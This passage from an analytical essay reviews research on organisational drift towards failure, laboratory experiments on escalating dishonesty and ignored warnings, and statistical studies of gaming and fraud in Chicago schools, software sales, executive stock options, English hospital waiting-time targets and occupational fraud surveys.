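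Small steps can add up to a surprisingly large change when people measure each one from the last. Suppose an airline extends a 300-hour maintenance interval ten times. Adding 20 per cent of the original interval each time, or 60 hours, would bring it to 900 hours, but adding 20 per cent of the current interval each time would bring it to about 1,860. The departure from the original standard compounds, although whether the risk grows at the same rate depends on the machine.

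Dekker, like Rasmussen, argues that scarcity and competition push organisations gradually towards failure. He stresses that people are usually doing normal work for sensible reasons, so an investigator who looks for a broken part or a bad employee may miss the cause. Some departures from procedure are even improvements, since the people who write procedures cannot foresee every situation.

### Calculated risk or honest belief

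Vaughan eventually concluded that the *Challenger* accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct". She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that it had first looked to her like a typical case of misconduct, with production pressure, broken rules and managers who "threw caution to the wind".

Vaughan rejected the view that managers are "amoral calculators" who break a rule whenever they expect the gain to exceed the penalty. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) accepts that this may often be true. In a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment, for example, executives admitted they had known it was illegal. But she finds the wider evidence weak. A researcher who examined 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies found that those involved had carefully weighed costs and benefits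 in only two. Researchers who followed white-collar offenders for 126 months found that imprisonment had not deterred them from reoffending.

These findings do not rule out calculation in private firms, where the gains may be larger. The studies are also limited, like much of the research on the other side, by their reliance on people's accounts of their motives after the event. Some researchers have instead given managers fictional dilemmas, but Vaughan objects that the managers can read in the descriptions which act is a violation and what its consequences could be. People at work seldom have such clear information.

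The two views require different remedies. Suppose a shortcut saves a manager 10 and carries a 5 per cent chance of a fine of 100. The expected fine is 5, so a calculating manager takes the shortcut. If the fine rises to 300, the expected fine becomes 15 and he stops. An engineer who sincerely believes that she is following the rules sees no chance of a fine, so raising it will not change what she does. She might change her mind if an outsider compared current practice with the original standard, or if somebody plotted all the past anomalies on one chart.

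The wrong remedy can make matters worse. Vaughan cites research in which tough enforcement sometimes reduced compliance. Punishing honest mistakes may also teach people to keep quiet about them. But training and safety slogans will do little about a manager who understands the danger and profits from it.

Both explanations can apply within one organisation. Senior managers may knowingly set a schedule that leaves too little time for some checks, while the engineers below them come to believe that the remaining checks are enough. In Vaughan's account, competition and scarce resources influence what people consider reasonable before they make any conscious choice. If so, removing a bad incentive would help, but probably slowly, because the accepted precedents would outlast it. Concealment is one way to tell the two explanations apart, because someone who knows that a departure from the rules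 is wrong is more likely to hide it from an inspector than to record it and send it up for approval.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents allows for disasters that happen without any gradual drift. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and concluded that complexity and tight coupling together will eventually cause a serious accident, however well people run the system.

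His claim covers fewer accidents than people often assume. Bills and colleagues quote him as writing that most accidents in risky systems came from a major, preventable failure, and that a "substantial minority" came from unexpected interactions. He later attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and, ultimately, sociocultural factors. Incentives could therefore still play a large part in accidents. Extra safeguards may even increase production pressure, because managers who feel protected are tempted to run the system faster.

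Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which appeared to have escaped Perrow's prediction. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Researchers describe constant training and overlapping checks in these organisations. Staff treat small errors as symptoms of a wider problem, and in an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about it.

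Their rewards seem to differ too. In an often-told story from the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony. Kerr's firms, by contrast, rewarded good news whether or not it was true.

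The Berkeley group chose its organisations because they had succeeded, which is as misleading as choosing cases because they failed. A long safe record could reflect good practice or good luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to separate the two in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Both the Berkeley group's theory and Perrow's could explain the absence of accidental nuclear war, so he examined near misses. He considered the case a hard test of Perrow's theory because the military had ample resources, strict discipline and strong reasons to put safety first.

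Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive towards the runway to stop them from taking off.

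In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan concluded that the evidence from the US nuclear weapons programme fitted Perrow's normal accident theory better than high reliability theory. He also found that the military often had reasons to play down its near misses, which made it harder to learn from them. His study is strong evidence that a clean record can conceal serious danger. It is weaker evidence that accidents are inevitable, because something stopped each near miss in time. The claim of inevitability is also hard to refute, since a system that has avoided an accident for fifty years could still have one later.

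### Recognising drift before a disaster

Theories of drift face a similar objection. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024), on drift in healthcare, says that investigators seem always to find early warning signs after a major accident. Rasmussen's work suggests they should expect to find broken rules too, because workers almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why "working to rule" is an effective form of strike. Investigators could probably find similar departures in organisations that never had a disaster, but nobody holds inquiries there. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigations. If every failure counts as drift, and every success as drift that has not yet caused a failure, the theory fits any outcome and cannot predict which organisations will fail.

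*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* (2026) proposes using electronic medical records to find out how common a practice is in ordinary work before investigators call it a deviation. If nurses skipped a check before an accident but also skip it on nine out of ten uneventful shifts, the omission alone does not explain the accident.

A proper test would start before anyone knew which organisations would fail. Researchers could choose a large group of plants, write down the standard each is supposed to meet, and record departures from it and production pressure over several years. If the theory is right, departures should increase the longer a plant goes without incident, and faster where the pressure is greater. The plants that move furthest from their standards should later have more serious accidents.

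The theory would be weakened if departures stayed level or declined through long quiet periods under heavy pressure, or if, over enough plants and years, those with the most drift had no more serious accidents than the rest. Near misses would give researchers more events to count, but reports of them are unreliable here because staff who have come to see a problem as normal stop reporting it. Looking for drift in advance is at least possible, since the Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat* already lists normalisation of deviance and production pressure among the threats that companies should look for.

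Existing research is a long way from such a test. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and narrowed 147 results to 33 studies of high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and rail. They describe a self-sustaining cycle in which deviations without bad consequences make people perceive less risk, which leads to more deviations. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. For example, clinicians disconnected monitors before patients had fully woken from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner. In a rail example, train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster.

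Some departures had better motives, and clinicians often explained that they wanted to spare patients discomfort or avoid useless steps. A practice can therefore drift without a misaligned incentive.

The review cannot show how common normalisation is or how often it ends in disaster. Sedlar and colleagues searched for studies that used the term or close variants, and a study of an organisation where departures never spread would have little reason to use it. Most of the papers were conceptual or reinterpreted existing accident reports and case studies. A single researcher coded them, and the team did not use a formal tool to assess their quality. The count for production pressure therefore measures how often authors discussed it, not how often it caused harm. The team also left out finance and retail, where there is no physical danger and the motives may differ.

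Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and untested. They recommend experiments with fictional work scenarios, in which researchers change one factor at a time and measure the effect on people's attitudes to a departure.

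## Laboratory experiments on escalating dishonesty and ignored warnings

Psychologists have run experiments on the steps in this process since the 1970s. Unlike accident reports, experiments can assign people to groups at random. If chance decides who works towards a target and who doesn't, the two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in honesty probably comes from the target. Writers on organisational failure often rely on the same few experiments, but some of these have held up better than others, and one author has disowned his own.

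### Targets and false reports

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds of a puzzle in which they made words from seven letters. One group was asked to do its best, a second had a goal of nine words, and a third had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it. The goal was hard, since only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had reached it.

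Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their answer sheets and workbooks in separate sealed boxes, so they had reason to think nobody could catch a lie. But each student's final puzzle used a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match each answer sheet to its workbook without learning anyone's name.

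| Instructions | Students | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 cases (15%) |
| Goal of nine words, flat fee | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 cases (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 cases (48%) |

Carelessness does not easily explain this pattern, because careless students should have understated their results about as often as they overstated them. That was roughly true of the do-your-best group but not of the other two. Most students with a goal reported honestly, and those who lied had usually come close to it. Only one student took money, $1, for a round they had reported as a miss, so people seemed to need to make the false claim before they could take the cash.

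The evidence that the goal alone increased dishonesty is weaker. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, a gap as large as that between 10.5 and 22.7 per cent would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for the gap between 10.5 and 30.2 per cent. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant either. The goals also produced no clear gain in output, although the one-minute limit left little room for extra effort to help.

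The lying did not grow either. Among the paid students, the share who claimed success exceeded the share who achieved it by 7.5 percentage points in both the first round and the last. This is only a weak test of escalation, because the students reported on all seven rounds in one sitting.

A later laboratory experiment, *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, studied goals over several periods and proposed that repeated high goals use up people's self-control, making them more likely to behave unethically. If so, pressure in one period could lead to dishonesty in the next. However, the idea that self-control gets used up is in doubt, as a 2016 replication across 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero.

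Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most associated with goal setting, disputed the wider case against it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and two co-authors replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), comparing goals to a strong medicine with benefits and predictable side effects. The 2004 experiment supports the claim that misreporting is one of those side effects, at least where nobody checks the figures.

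### Accepting misconduct in small steps

Readers should no longer rely on the experiment closest to the normalisation of deviance. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that people who check others' work are more likely to accept exaggeration if it grows gradually.

In the first of their four studies, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected somebody else's estimate of its contents. Half of them saw estimates that stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Participants earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, but risked a one-in-ten check and a $5 penalty if it was badly wrong. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so even a person who noticed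 the exaggeration had a slight financial reason to approve it.

In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group reportedly approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. In a second study, 74 people made their own estimates after a similar process. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, which would suggest that the gradual increase had shifted people's judgement as well as their willingness to approve.

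In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. The replication did not confirm the original results, and he said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. His statement appears on the paper's page at Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's collaborators disclosed who had handled their data. According to the page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data or the files needed to reproduce the results.

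In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) introduced what they described as evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino had co-authored. The 2009 paper is not one of them. Gino has denied committing fraud. Harvard University fired her in May 2025, according to a review of Bazerman's book *Inside An Academic Scandal*. The reasons not to rely on the 2009 paper are the failed replication and Bazerman's withdrawal of support, and a replication can fail even when the original data are genuine.

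One of the four is a 2012 paper claiming that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top. Its journal retracted it in 2021. FORRT's *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, a record in a database of replications, lists Gino, Bazerman and Dan Ariely among the paper's five authors. Ariely also co-wrote the 2016 study of dishonesty and the brain described below, but a shared author is not evidence that the later study's data are unsound. Gino was not an author of any other experiment discussed here.

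Without the 2009 paper, there is much less experimental support for the idea that overseers accept slow decline more readily than sudden decline. The other experiments on gradual dishonesty concern people's own conduct, and their findings may not apply to how people judge the conduct of others.

### Small temptations before large ones

*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether small acts of cheating lead to larger ones. In one experiment, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope under one of three payment schemes, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. One group earned $2.50 per correct answer throughout. Another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50. The third group's rate rose from $0.25 to $1 to $2.50, and these students cheated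 at about double the rate of the others.

The constant-pay group is the most informative comparison. Its members had three opportunities to cheat, like the gradual group, so practice alone cannot explain the difference. Welsh and colleagues argue that people can easily excuse a 25-cent lie, and that doing so makes the next lie easier to excuse.

Cheating in the gradual group rose less than the name "slippery slope" implies. The researchers, quoted by Big Think, say that 50 per cent of these students cheated in the first round and 60 per cent in the last, against about 30 per cent of the abrupt group in its final round. The gradual group's reward grew tenfold over those rounds. If the 73 students were split evenly, the gap between 60 and 30 per cent is about seven people. In another experiment, the researchers prevented the cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just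 beforehand.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four studies that found the opposite pattern. People were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act if they had the chance straight away than if they had already taken part in minor corruption. This is hard to reconcile with Welsh's results, in which students who could earn the full $2.50 from the first round cheated less than those who worked up to it. The results may conflict because bribing someone feels different from padding a test score, but together they do not support a general rule that small offences lead to large ones.

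In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) tested whether a person's dishonesty grows over many trials. Eighty volunteers, 25 of them in a brain scanner, advised a partner on how much money was in a series of jars. The payment rules changed between blocks of trials, so that a false estimate could help or harm the volunteer, the partner or both. Dishonesty that benefited the volunteer increased with repetition, while dishonesty that helped only the partner did not.

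The scans suggested why. Activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional reactions, fell as self-serving lies continued. According to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a drop from one trial to the next predicted how much more dishonest the person would be on the following trial. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to observing compounding, because a lie appears to weaken the reaction that would have restrained the next one.

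But the brain evidence comes from a small group. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American, in *Liar, Liar*, that the results needed replicating in a larger sample. Dishonesty also doesn't always rise with repetition. In the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), it showed a slight downward trend. The payment rule may explain the difference. Garrett's team paid volunteers for one randomly chosen trial, while the later experiment counted every correct trial towards payment, so people may have grown used to the reward and stopped finding it worth a lie. The trend was exploratory and falls well short of a failed replication.

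Dishonesty may also increase late in a session because people know it is their last chance to cheat. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists this "cheat-at-the-end effect" alongside the slippery slope in earlier research. It would raise dishonesty even if earlier lies had not changed anyone. It can't account for Welsh's comparison, where every group had the same last round, but it may complicate studies that follow a single group over time.

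### Near misses that look like successes

The experiments so far concern lying, but people can also make a failure more likely by honestly misreading a warning, as Vaughan thought the *Challenger* engineers had done. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

In one study, students and NASA managers and contractors judged the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the manager of the lucky mission much more like the manager of the successful mission than the manager of the failed one. An organisation that promotes managers on such judgements would reward risky decisions as well as luck.

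In another study, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to choose between driving through possible bad weather and waiting. All of them had the same information about the odds of damage, but those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these near misses had made the same probability of damage feel less dangerous.

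Outside the laboratory, a similar reaction can be sensible. Suppose an engineer does not know whether a storm damages a rover 20 per cent of the time or 60 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely. Her estimate of the risk starts at 40 per cent and should fall to about 24 per cent after three safe passages, because three escapes are much more likely if the true figure is 20 per cent. She would be wrong to treat the escapes as proof of safety, or to ignore how close each one came to disaster. The experiment isolates the error because participants were told the odds, which real managers rarely know.

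Later work by the same researchers found that a near miss can also make people more careful. Their 2012 study with Matthew Cronin distinguished near misses that people remember as a disaster avoided from those they remember as a disaster that almost happened. The second kind encouraged protective action, so whether a near miss leads to further risk-taking depends partly on how people remember it. The research teams overlap, so these studies extend the 2008 finding without independently replicating it.

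### Spending more on one's own mistake

The person who caused a problem may be the worst person to decide what to do once it is obvious. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students, who played an executive distributing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division received the first $10 million, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

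Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million, while the other groups gave it roughly $8 million to $10 million. The extra $3 million or more probably came from their responsibility for the original decision, because any need the struggling division had for more money was the same for students who had inherited the failure.

Replications have had mixed results. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) did not find the effect in a series of experiments on marketing decisions, some of them modelled closely on Staw's. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed a much larger body of research and found that personal responsibility does tend to increase commitment to a failing project, although the average effect is modest and many other factors also affect commitment.

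It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Staw's students made only one further investment, so his experiment could not show whether commitment would keep escalating. In *Continuing Investment Under Conditions of Failure* (1986), McCain let people invest repeatedly and found that they made the extra commitment mostly in the early rounds, then cut back as the failures continued. That looks more like self-correction after a costly delay than compounding. However, his participants had no reputations to protect, and no superior had publicly endorsed the project.

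### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

Each of these experiments tests one link in a possible feedback loop, but hardly any test the whole loop. In the word puzzle, every round began with new letters, so a student who lied in round two had no hidden shortfall to make up in round three. In a firm, last month's false figure often raises this month's target or leaves a gap to cover, as in the costly cover-up described earlier. The experiments leave out this financial route, so they can detect only changes in the person, such as a fading sense of guilt or risk, over an hour or so.

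The experiments also leave out hierarchy. An employee can learn which lies are acceptable from a supervisor whose own bonus may depend on them. Over several years, honest people may resign and successful cheats may become managers. Any of these could make a small laboratory effect much larger. But workplaces have restraints that researchers deliberately remove. Schweitzer and colleagues took great care to make students feel anonymous, and they accept that goals may not significantly increase dishonesty where results are visible and people have to answer for them.

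A career is worth far more than $2.50 a question, which increases both the temptation to lie and the penalty for getting caught. The size of a laboratory effect is therefore a poor guide to its size in a company, and it would be wrong to project a rise from 50 to 60 per cent over three rounds across ten years.

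## Statistical studies of gaming and fraud

Researchers have to use records from schools and companies to measure these effects outside the laboratory. People who cheat try to keep it out of those records, so the best studies look for traces that cheaters did not think to hide.

### Altered answers in Chicago classrooms

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) examined the answers that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave to every question on a standard multiple-choice exam between 1993 and 2000. It looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had cheated.

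The first was a large jump in a class's scores that did not last, because pupils keep what they have learned but not the answers that somebody else filled in. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against all the others and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 0.95² + 0.9², or about 1.7 out of a possible 2. A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5.

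The second sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and large score swings can each appear in a class by chance. Across most classes the two were only weakly related, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large score swings rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method missed many cases when they tested it on answers they had altered themselves. For example, when they corrected six answers for half of a class, it detected the change less than 60 per cent of the time.

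In 2002 the school system let researchers check their method for detecting cheating by retesting more than 100 classes under conditions that ruled it out. The most suspicious classes had gained 28.8 points in reading that year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest a few weeks later, they scored 16.2 points lower. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answer patterns kept all of their reading gains.

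Jacob and Levitt used two policy changes in Chicago to test whether incentives affected cheating. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in certain grades who failed the exam. In classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the likelihood of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Classes equally far above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. A general decline in honesty would not explain that difference. The threat alone seems to have been enough, since the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years.

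The evidence that cheating grows over time is weaker. A class that cheated in one subject was 9.6 percentage points more likely to cheat in it again the following year, which shows persistence but not escalation. Cheating could compound if teachers who inherit pupils with inflated scores have to inflate them again or appear to have taught them nothing. But the method for detecting cheating relies on scores failing to hold up the next year, so it would tend to miss the schools where this was happening.

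### Discounts to close a deal in time

Software salespeople often earn a higher rate of commission the more they sell in a quarter. Suppose a company pays 5 per cent on the first $1 million and 20 per cent on everything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million will earn $100,000 from a $500,000 deal if it closes this quarter, but only $25,000 if it becomes the first deal of the next one. She could offer the customer a 20 per cent discount to sign now and still earn $80,000. The company would lose $100,000 in revenue and pay her $55,000 more in commission than if she had closed the deal at full price next quarter.

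Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. Larkin also tested whether the vendor was charging different customers different prices, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

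The loss is large but need not compound. The commission calculation resets each quarter, so the loss should stay at about the same share of revenue.

A bonus scheme can also affect the people who are supposed to supervise it. Sales managers often have quotas of their own, and a manager just short of hers has a reason to keep a poor salesperson whose few sales still count towards it. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used records from 244 firms and estimated that this motive explained 13 to 15 per cent of decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas. The estimate covers only managers' decisions, so it does not show whether weak supervision then led to more gaming by salespeople, which could compound the harm.

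Companies rarely let researchers assign incentives at random, but Pierce and his colleagues report one such experiment at 294 car dealerships in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*. Some dealerships received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return the money if they missed their targets, while others received the same bonuses afterwards. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent, or $45 million over four months, which the researchers attribute partly to a stronger incentive to game the scheme.

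### Share options and false accounts

A share option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price set in advance. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy shares at $50, today's price. If false accounts push the price up to $70, she gains $20 on each option. If the fraud comes to light and the price falls to $20, she doesn't use them, while a shareholder loses $30 on each share.

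Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found a pattern that fits this one-sided bet. They studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Companies were more likely to have misreported if the chief executive's options gained more from a rise in the share price. Burns and Kedia found no such link for shares, long-term incentive payments or salary and bonus. An earlier study by Kedia, *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?*, covered 224 companies that restated. Those with large downward corrections had granted about 50 per cent more options than similar companies.

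However, companies do not grant options at random. Young technology companies, for example, may grant more options and also have accounts that depend more on judgement. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* tried to address this by matching chief executives whose companies and circumstances looked similar. The positive link disappeared, and the study found some evidence that irregularities were less common where executives had stronger share-based incentives.

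Later work may explain part of the disagreement. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, a paper by Christopher Armstrong, Daniel Taylor and two colleagues found a strong link between misreporting and how much a manager's wealth depends on changes in risk. Options create more of this dependence than ordinary shares do, because greater swings in the share price make an option more valuable. Grouping the two as "equity incentives" could therefore hide an effect that comes mainly from options.

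Even studies that attribute misreporting to stock options disagree about which options encourage it. *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (2007) found that misstatements were much more likely when chief executives held large amounts of options that were already profitable. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found more manipulation among chief executives whose options were currently worthless. Both findings could be true, since executives with profitable options have gains to protect and those with worthless options have little to lose. But a theory that can explain either result is difficult to test, and these studies are weaker evidence about incentives than the Chicago study.

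The evidence that opportunity matters is clearer. Some companies backdated options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Heron and Lie (2006) estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23 per cent of the unscheduled grants they studied from before 29 August 2002, when a new American rule required executives to report grants within two days. Afterwards the figure was 10 per cent overall but 19.9 per cent for grants that were reported late. This suggests that the rule itself made a difference, although dishonest companies may also have been more likely to file late. A cheap disclosure rule seems to have prevented much of this gaming while leaving executives with the same incentive.

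### Shorter waits in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the English health service set strict targets for waiting times, published each hospital's results and threatened the jobs of managers who missed the targets. Bevan and Hood describe the gaming that followed. Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. A consultant there estimated that at least 25 patients had lost some vision over two years as a result.

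Long waits nevertheless became less common in England. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the targets. The study measured how the share of patients waiting more than six, nine and twelve months changed in each country. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between those changes is the effect of the targets. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures, although the size of the effect differed between the two.

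Managers can falsify a waiting list, so shorter recorded waits are not enough to show that patients were better off. *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, a 2010 follow-up by the same researchers, examined other outcomes and found no sign that hospitals had moved effort away from less closely monitored work or that patients were in worse health when they left. This is good evidence that a flawed proxy measure can do more good than harm on average. However, an average can conceal terrible care at a single hospital, as at Mid Staffordshire, or harm to a particular group, such as the eye patients in Bristol. Still, abolishing the targets because of the gaming might have brought back the long waits.

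### Optimistic forecasts that needed covering

*Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) examines how false accounts begin, using 49 companies that the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had disciplined over their accounts. In about a quarter of the cases, the misstatement met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily dishonest. When results then fell short of the optimistic figure, executives were more likely to have to lie.

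Accounting rules can turn one optimistic guess into a growing problem. Suppose a company sells goods worth 100 on credit each year and never collects 10 of that. An overconfident executive expects to lose only 4, so he overstates the first year's profit by 6. In the second year he has to record the missing 6 plus that year's bad debts of 10. To report the same profit again, he has to hide 12, and in the third year 18. The first 6 could have been an honest mistake, but he would know that the 12 was false.

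The hidden total grows by 6 every year, as in the earlier example of a cover-up that costs nothing to maintain, but what he would have to confess changes from a bad forecast to a fraud.

Schrand and Zechman's study is some of the best evidence that small misstatements can lead to larger ones in real companies, but it has two important limits. First, the SEC had already caught all 49 companies, so the group leaves out executives whose optimistic forecasts came true, or who missed their forecasts and admitted it. Second, the larger samples they also used, including one of technology companies, tested whether overconfident executives were more likely to misstate their accounts. The results supported their explanation but did not measure how fast the false figures grow.

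The other limit is that the process in this account begins with overconfidence, which is closer to error than to a bad incentive. Incentives may matter more at the second step, when the executive chooses between admitting the error and hiding it. An inflated share price, for example, gives managers a reason to keep it inflated, and *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* found that managers of overvalued companies took steps to support the price.

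### Losses per month of fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly asks its members about the largest fraud they have recently investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The cases are useful for testing whether hidden harm grows faster over time, but they are not direct evidence about misaligned incentives because most involved theft.

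Frauds that lasted longer cost more, but they would even if the thieves took the same amount every month, so the loss per month is more informative. ACFE groups the cases by duration, so the table below estimates the monthly loss by dividing each group's median loss by the midpoint of its duration range.

| Months before detection | Share of cases | Median loss | Assumed duration in months | Loss per month |
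|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | 33% | $40,000 | 3.5 | $11,400 |
| 7–12 | 23% | $100,000 | 9.5 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 | 9% | $150,000 | 15.5 | $9,700 |
| 19–24 | 13% | $168,000 | 21.5 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 | 9% | $250,000 | 30.5 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 | 4% | $429,000 | 42.5 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 | 4% | $800,000 | 54.5 | $14,700 |
| More than 60 | 5% | $1,115,000 | unknown | less than $18,600 |

The monthly loss falls for the first two years and then rises. The last group has no upper limit on duration, so its monthly loss depends on a guess about how long those frauds typically lasted. If they lasted seven years, the loss would be about $13,300 a month. The first group's figure is also unreliable, because it would be $20,000 if the typical duration were two months and $8,000 if it were five.

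Across the full range of durations, fraud losses are closer to steady accumulation than to rapid compounding. Frauds in the 49–60 month group lasted about 16 times as long as those in the shortest group and cost 20 times as much. If the amount taken each month had grown by 30 per cent a year, they would have cost about 29 times as much as those in the shortest group.

But each row of the table contains different frauds, so the late rise could appear even if no thief stole faster over time. According to ACFE, frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and cost $6,300 a month, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $20,700 a month. Executives therefore probably make up a larger share of the long-running cases, and they may have been stealing faster from the start.

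Differences in how long frauds survive can also hide real growth in their monthly losses. An employee who takes $50,000 a month is likely to be noticed quickly, while one who takes $500 can continue for years. The frauds that last five years may therefore be the ones that began slowly, and their monthly losses could have risen a great deal and still look ordinary beside those of short frauds that took large sums from the start. The survey adds to this bias because it collects each investigator's largest case, and a two-month fraud has to take money unusually fast to be the largest.

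These biases work in opposite directions, and the published table does not show which is larger. To settle the question, researchers would need the amount stolen in each month of each fraud, so that they could compare early and late months within the same case. It would also help to know whether thieves recruited others over time. Frauds with three or more perpetrators cost $27,000 a month, compared with $4,600 for people acting alone, but ACFE does not report how many of those groups started with one person.

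The ACFE survey contains one hint about incentives. Among the behavioural warning signs that investigators had noticed in perpetrators, "excessive pressure from within the organization" was associated with the highest median loss, at $532,000. Pressure may lead to larger frauds. Alternatively, senior people, who can steal more, may be under more pressure or may mention it more often once caught.

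### Estimating undetected fraud

All of these comparisons rely on discovered frauds, often revealed by a tip. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal, gave researchers an unusual chance to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, so existing frauds were more likely to be discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared how often fraud was discovered at these companies and at others.

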